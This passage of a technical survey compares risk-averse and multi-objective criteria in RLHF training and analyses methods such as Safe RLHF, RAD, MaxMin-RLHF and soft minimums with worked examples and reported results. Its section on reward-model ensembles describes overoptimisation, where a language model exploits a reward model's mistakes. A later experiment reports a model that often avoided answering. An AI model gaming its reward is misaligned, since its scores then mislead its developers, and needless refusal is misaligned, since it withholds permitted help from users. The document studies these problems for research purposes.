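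*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of applying the utility at each step and then summing the results. Suppose a water truck serves two villages in two-day runs. It can deliver 3 loads a day if it stays at one village for both days, 2.5 a day if it changes village overnight, or 1 load to each village every day. The utility is the number of loads that the worse-served village receives.

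| Plan | Loads per run | Utility of the averages | Average utility of runs | Sum of daily utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin and stay at one village | (6, 0) or (0, 6) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One village each day | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both villages every day | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each criterion selects a different plan. If the utility were the total number of loads, all three would select the first. The right choice depends on how long the villages can store water. If they can store it for months, the averages matter. If it keeps for two days, each run matters, and if it doesn't keep overnight, each day does. Similarly, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends the utility of the averages when an agent will use a policy many times and the returns accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic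 Environments* (2024) recommends the average utility for medical treatment, because each patient cares about their own outcome.

The criteria also differ in whether the agent needs commitment or memory. Under the utility of the averages, the best plan is to toss the coin. But once the coin has chosen a village, staying there is worth 0 for that run, so an agent that applies the criterion again will switch to serving a different village each day. It has to commit to the coin, as a CVaR agent has to commit to A. Under the average utility of runs, the agent has no reason to change its plan because its objective is an expected utility, but on the second day it must remember which village it has already served. Under the sum of daily utilities, the agent needs neither commitment nor memory, because each day's utility is a Markovian reward.

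*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the two main criteria as special cases of a more general choice between assessing risk before or after combining the objectives. Both use the expected value as the risk measure. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers in planning and reinforcement learning most often use the utility of the averages, while the average utility is naturally sensitive to risk.

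Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can require all three timescales. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxin. A high dose can do harm within a day, while smaller doses can do harm over a month or many months. The harm rises most steeply around a dose of 25 a day or 400 a month. Apart from random variation, the most toxic task would give the most skilled worker a daily dose of 17.5 and the other two 28 and 56. To keep every daily dose below 25, the company must always give that task to the most skilled worker, who then receives 525 a month. Sharing the task lowers that worker's monthly dose but puts someone else above 25 for the day. Mertens and colleagues report that the three criteria lead to different schedules, and combining them leads to another. They conclude that the field needs new algorithms that optimise for several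 timescales at once.

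## How do AI training methods combine risk-averse and constrained objectives?

Language models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. Training usually also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

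A developer may train separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities, which serve as the component objectives. A state is one prompt together with one outcome of the random draws that produce a response. The developer can combine the rewards for each response and then assess the distribution of the combined reward, or assess each reward's distribution and then combine the results.

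### The weighted sum

According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods, developers usually combine several objectives in a weighted sum. One of its examples, Kimi k1.5, combines rewards for checkable answers, scores from a learned reward model and a reward for length. Because training maximises the average, adding the objectives before averaging gives the same result as averaging them first, and a sum with fixed positive weights satisfies both ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

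*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up different users' utilities, and states its assumption that each user follows expected utility. It also assumes that the combined ranking treats users symmetrically. That assumption has no obvious counterpart when the objectives being combined are helpfulness and correct formatting.

The weights that training gives to different rewards can differ from the ones a developer chose. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) compares two common methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, adds up each response's raw rewards and compares the totals, so a reward with a wide range can dominate. Group Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO) rescales each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the group, then averages the rewards. The rescaling cancels any weight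 the developer applied beforehand. For example, multiplying the reward for an "optional" criterion by 0.3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.3, and the rescaling divides by that standard deviation.

Rescaling also makes a reward's weight vary from prompt to prompt, whereas Harsanyi's weights stay fixed. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a reward's weight is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. A change that gains 2 on the first prompt and loses 1 on the second raises the reward's average but lowers the weighted total. If the other rewards stay the same or rise very slightly, ranking by the weighted total violates ex ante Pareto.

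### Limits on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. Training enforces the limit by applying a multiplier λ to the cost and adjusting λ along with the language model, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes.

At each step, the language model therefore learns from a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends this to many objectives, with fixed weights on some and learned multipliers on the rest. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction and tests it on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters.

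For a given λ, training gives the same result whether it combines reward and cost before or after averaging. But the cost limit can still violate independence and statewise dominance, as in the earlier machine example.

A limit on the average also gives weak protection against rare harm. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 18, the average is 0, so the model meets a limit of 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the limit on expected cost as a relaxation that makes the problem feasible to solve.

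*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares several successors. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the limit holds, but the limit still applies to average cost, so it doesn't rule out the 10% of responses with a cost of 18. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates its response.

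### Limits on the worst costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD, sorts the new model's costs and a reference model's costs separately from lowest to highest, then compares them rank by rank. At each rank, it records how much lower the new model's cost is, or 0 if the cost is higher. A weighted average of these improvements must reach a set level. Equal weights target the average cost, and putting all the weight on the highest costs targets CVaR.

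Because increases are recorded as 0, a model can pass even if it raises the cost at some ranks. For example, with equal weights and a required improvement of 10, a model that lowers the cost by 20 at half of the ranks passes, however much it raises the cost at the others. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen measure of risk falls by at least the required improvement minus the weighted average of any increases. They report that these increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

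RAD first applies the risk criterion to the cost, then uses a multiplier to combine the result with the average reward. This order can violate statewise dominance. The table covers two equally likely prompts and uses a simplified rule, average helpfulness minus the CVaR of cost at α = 0.5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average helpfulness | CVaR of cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | Helpfulness 1, cost 0 | Helpfulness 4, cost 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
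| Policy Q | Helpfulness 0.9, cost 0 | Helpfulness 1.9, cost 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The rule prefers Q, even though helpfulness minus cost is 0.1 higher under P on both prompts. A developer might accept this if no amount of helpfulness elsewhere makes up for the worst responses. The rule does satisfy ex ante Pareto, because any policy with higher average helpfulness and a lower CVaR of cost gets a higher combined score.

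To test RAD, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the Alpaca instruction dataset. They then trained a reward model and a cost model on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. The main baseline was Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models and a comparable limit. The researchers trained with three random seeds and used the cost model to classify responses to test prompts as safe or unsafe.

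| Method | Safe responses (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55% ± 0 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% ± 0 |

Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower CVaR of cost but a higher average cost, and its responses won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness reward. The cost model provided both the training signal and the safety ratings, so the 97% figure is mainly evidence that training improved the scores it optimised.

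A more independent test used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version won 28.6% ± 7.8 of comparisons and lost 24.9% ± 6.6, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A version that gives gradually more weight to higher costs had a clearer lead, winning 30.4% ± 2.0 and losing 20.7% ± 2.7.

Two deep reinforcement learning methods outside language models combine objectives in the same order. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises average return subject to a limit on the CVaR of a run's total cost, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes the same kind of limit. A fixed multiplier on the CVaR would therefore allow the same violation of statewise dominance.

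### CVaR of the reward

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before applying CVaR. A response can count among the worst either because the reward model gives it a low score or because training has made it much more likely than it was in the original model. Subtracting the penalty first, like scoring the total, can override a preference that separate CVaR criteria for the reward and the penalty would share.

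In the version that Liu and colleagues build on, training calculates the CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This penalises variation between responses to the same prompt, but not variation between prompts. Suppose a model always gives a harmful response to one prompt in 100, with a reward of −10, and gets 0 on the others. The harmful prompt has a CVaR of −10 at any α, so the average over prompts is −0.1, the same as the expected reward. The CVaR over the worst 1% of all responses would be −10. RAD pools all prompts when it compares costs, so its CVaR version counts a prompt like this in the tail.

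Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can change the level of caution without retraining. Their main tests use Pythia-70M on three tasks, with five random seeds. On a task that rewards harmless responses, the model had a CVaR of 8.54 ± 0.16 at α = 0.2, a level it had not seen in training. A model trained for that level by the earlier method reached 8.58 ± 0.19, and one trained at α = 0.9 reached only 5.57 ± 0.22.

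More cautious training did not seem to lower average performance on this task. When evaluated at α = 0.8, which is close to the ordinary average, the more cautious model, trained at α = 0.1, scored 9.14 ± 0.20, and the one trained at α = 0.9 scored 8.74 ± 0.22. On a task that rewards positive film reviews, the more cautious model scored lower (0.79 versus 0.89), but the standard deviations were about 0.25. Each task had a single learned reward or cost, so the experiment did not test how to combine several rewards or costs.

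Training on the tail also needs many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the simplest method discards every response outside the tail, or 99 out of every 100 when α = 0.01.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) works with diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. It minimises a mixture of the average and the CVaR of a single cost. As in the earlier approach, it fixes the threshold τ and then searches over thresholds.

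### The lowest reward

A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models to estimate the same reward. One of its methods scores each response by its lowest estimate, then maximises the average of these scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses the lowest estimate for each response.

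*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reverses the order for groups of users with different preferences. It averages each group's reward over prompts and responses, then maximises the lowest average. In the earlier example with options X and Y, if the states are responses and the payoffs are rewards, the ensemble rule chooses Y (0.4, against 0 for X), while MaxMin-RLHF chooses X (0.5, against 0.4 for Y).

The ensemble rule violates ex ante Pareto because it prefers Y even though both reward models give X a higher average. MaxMin-RLHF violates statewise dominance because it prefers X even though every response under X gives one of the groups 0, while every response under Y gives the worse-off group 0.4.

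Whether the ensemble rule is too cautious depends on how the reward models make mistakes. If one of them is right about every response, X is worth 0.5 on average, no matter which one is right, so choosing Y loses 0.1. If either could be wrong about any response, X might be worth 0 every time. Overoptimisation seems closer to this second case, because training pushes the language model towards responses that a particular reward model overrates.

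Taking the minimum works only if at least one reward model avoids the mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it, because the models can share errors. In one case, training against an ensemble still quickly made outputs shorter and less likely to contain numbers.

Averaging first lets good responses make up for bad ones within the same group of users. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) repeats the usual advice that averaging first suits policies whose rewards accumulate over many runs. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups, but questions whether it remains fair when the minority group is very small.

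Other group methods also assess each group before combining the results. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines average rewards using a family of non-linear formulas that has the minimum as its limit. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that takes a weighted sum of the groups' losses, using the worst possible weights. If the weights are unrestricted, this puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. *TPO* (2026) takes the worst case over preference labels and prompts within each group, and then over the weights on the groups. If the states are the possible prompts and labels, this order can violate statewise dominance, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

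### Soft minimums

Soft minimums fall between the average and the minimum, giving more weight to low results but still counting the others. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) proposes a set of such functions for AI systems that must serve conflicting human values. Agents using the best-performing function learned faster than those using an earlier threshold-based method on three of four simulated tasks, and performed equally well after learning. In a forum post, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert say they are "moderately convinced" that research on multi-objective reinforcement learning could help make superintelligent AI safe.

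Like the minimum, a soft minimum can violate ex ante Pareto if it combines the objectives' results in each run before averaging across runs, and it can violate statewise dominance if it combines the objectives' averages.

Some formulas also give a lower score when one objective improves. Skalse and Abate define a smooth version of the minimum for average returns. The natural formula is a weighted average that weights each return J in proportion to exp(−αJ), where α sets how strongly low returns dominate. At α = 1, returns of 0 and 1 score 0.27, but returns of 0 and 10 score less than 0.001, because the improved objective loses almost all its weight.

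Montero and colleagues use a formula that avoids this problem. For each response, they rescale M rewards as in GDPO and combine the results Z₁, …, Z_M into

−(1/k) ln[(exp(−kZ₁) + … + exp(−kZ_M))/M]

This is the entropic score with objectives in place of states, so it moves from the average towards the minimum as k grows. It rises whenever any Z rises. Training then averages the scores over responses, so the method is averse to differences between objectives rather than to rare bad responses, although *RVPO* calls it "risk-sensitive".

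If we treat the payoffs of X and Y as the rescaled rewards, the method violates ex ante Pareto at k = 1. It ranks Y above X, by 0.4 to 0.38, although both rewards have a higher average under X.

The main experiment used medical questions, with between 5 and 17 criteria for judging each answer. GPT-4o-mini decided whether an answer met each criterion. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each method, and tested them on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the mean scores and standard deviations were:

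| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| One overall grade (GRPO) | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.143 ± 0.117 |
| Weighted sum (GRPO) | 0.232 ± 0.006 | 0.039 ± 0.078 |
| Average of rescaled rewards (GDPO) | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| Minimum | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 0.222 ± 0.018 | 0.153 ± 0.080 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

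The methods differed most at the end of training, when the two linear combinations had lost most of their earlier performance. At the best checkpoint, the soft minimum outperformed the ordinary minimum and a single overall grade, but only by an amount within the variation between runs. With 3 billion parameters, the soft minimum and GDPO were almost equal at their best, 0.180 and 0.178. In a separate experiment on using software tools, with only two rewards, the methods ended with similar accuracy.

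Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k based on its HealthBench results at 7 billion parameters and reused it for the other two model sizes, so the results for those sizes are a better test. At 7 billion, with one run per method, adding fixed weights after the rescaling raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. Part of the soft minimum's advantage over GDPO may therefore come from GDPO's lack of suitable weights.

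A soft minimum can also give too much influence to an unreliable reward. When Montero and colleagues replaced the judgments on one criterion with noise, that criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the ordinary minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. HealthBench scores hardly changed in either case.

*C-MORAL* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a language model that modifies molecules to improve several properties at once. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the rewards with their geometric mean raised the success rate from 24.2% to 39.7% under GRPO. If the method combines the rewards for each molecule before averaging, it too can violate ex ante Pareto.

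### Transforming a reward before adding it

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) add the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, but first transform the harmlessness reward. They double it if it is negative and replace a positive reward r with ln(1 + r). Under a plain sum, a response with helpfulness 3 and harmlessness −2 ties with one that has helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0. After the transformation, the first scores −1 and the second still scores 1.

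The method transforms the rewards for each response, adds them, and then averages over responses. The transformed reward works as a risk-averse utility, so the component still follows expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem applies. The rule therefore satisfies ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, provided the developer accepts the transformed reward as the measure of harmlessness.

The experiment used Gemma 2B both as the language model and as the basis for two reward models. The training data came from Anthropic's human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the baseline was the plain sum of the two rewards. The transformation's parameters were chosen on separate validation data. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, then compared responses to test prompts.

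| Comparison with the plain sum | Preference rate, ties counted as half | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.52 |

Here ± is a standard error. The two harmlessness figures imply that more than half of the comparisons were ties. Each test set had about 2,000 prompts, which alone would produce a standard error of this size, so the reported standard errors probably leave out variation between training runs.

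Without the steeper penalty below zero, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering, and harmlessness also fell slightly. Penalising harm more strongly therefore improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in this experiment.

### Better scores and better rules

In the HealthBench experiment, the final measure was an average of scores on the criteria. The soft minimum did well by that measure, which is evidence that training with the soft minimum helps a model reach a high average, but not that a developer should want the soft minimum instead of the average.

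The difference is clearer in the rule that subtracts a variance penalty. With the penalty used for the medical questions, raising a criterion's reward lowers the total once that reward is more than half a unit above the response's average across criteria. For example, rescaled rewards of (0, 0) score 0, while (0, 4) scores 2 − 4 = −2. This violates Pareto even without uncertainty. Yet for the 7-billion-parameter model, this rule had the highest mean score at the best checkpoint and tied for the highest at the end of training.

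Research on justification mostly uses other axioms. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that correspond to known voting rules and prove which voting axioms each satisfies. They note that the usual way of training a reward model corresponds to the Borda count, which scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) discusses work on whether a learned reward respects unanimous preferences and pairwise majority preferences.

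These axioms concern disagreement between people about which response is better, not whether to assess risk before or after combining objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that some proposed links between RLHF and social choice have appeared only in preprints and are not settled practice.

None of these experiments tests the conflict between ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance. RAD applies a tail criterion to cost alone, Liu and colleagues train on one reward or cost at a time, and the ensemble and soft-minimum methods average over responses. A direct test would train one model on the sum of separate CVaR scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another on the CVaR of the summed rewards. It would then check whether the first model has higher CVaR scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness while the second has higher summed rewards.

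Helpfulness and harmlessness seem a good pair for such a test because their CVaR scores would depend on largely different responses, as they do for option X. Refusals are often among the worst responses for helpfulness, while compliance with a dangerous request is among the worst for harmlessness.
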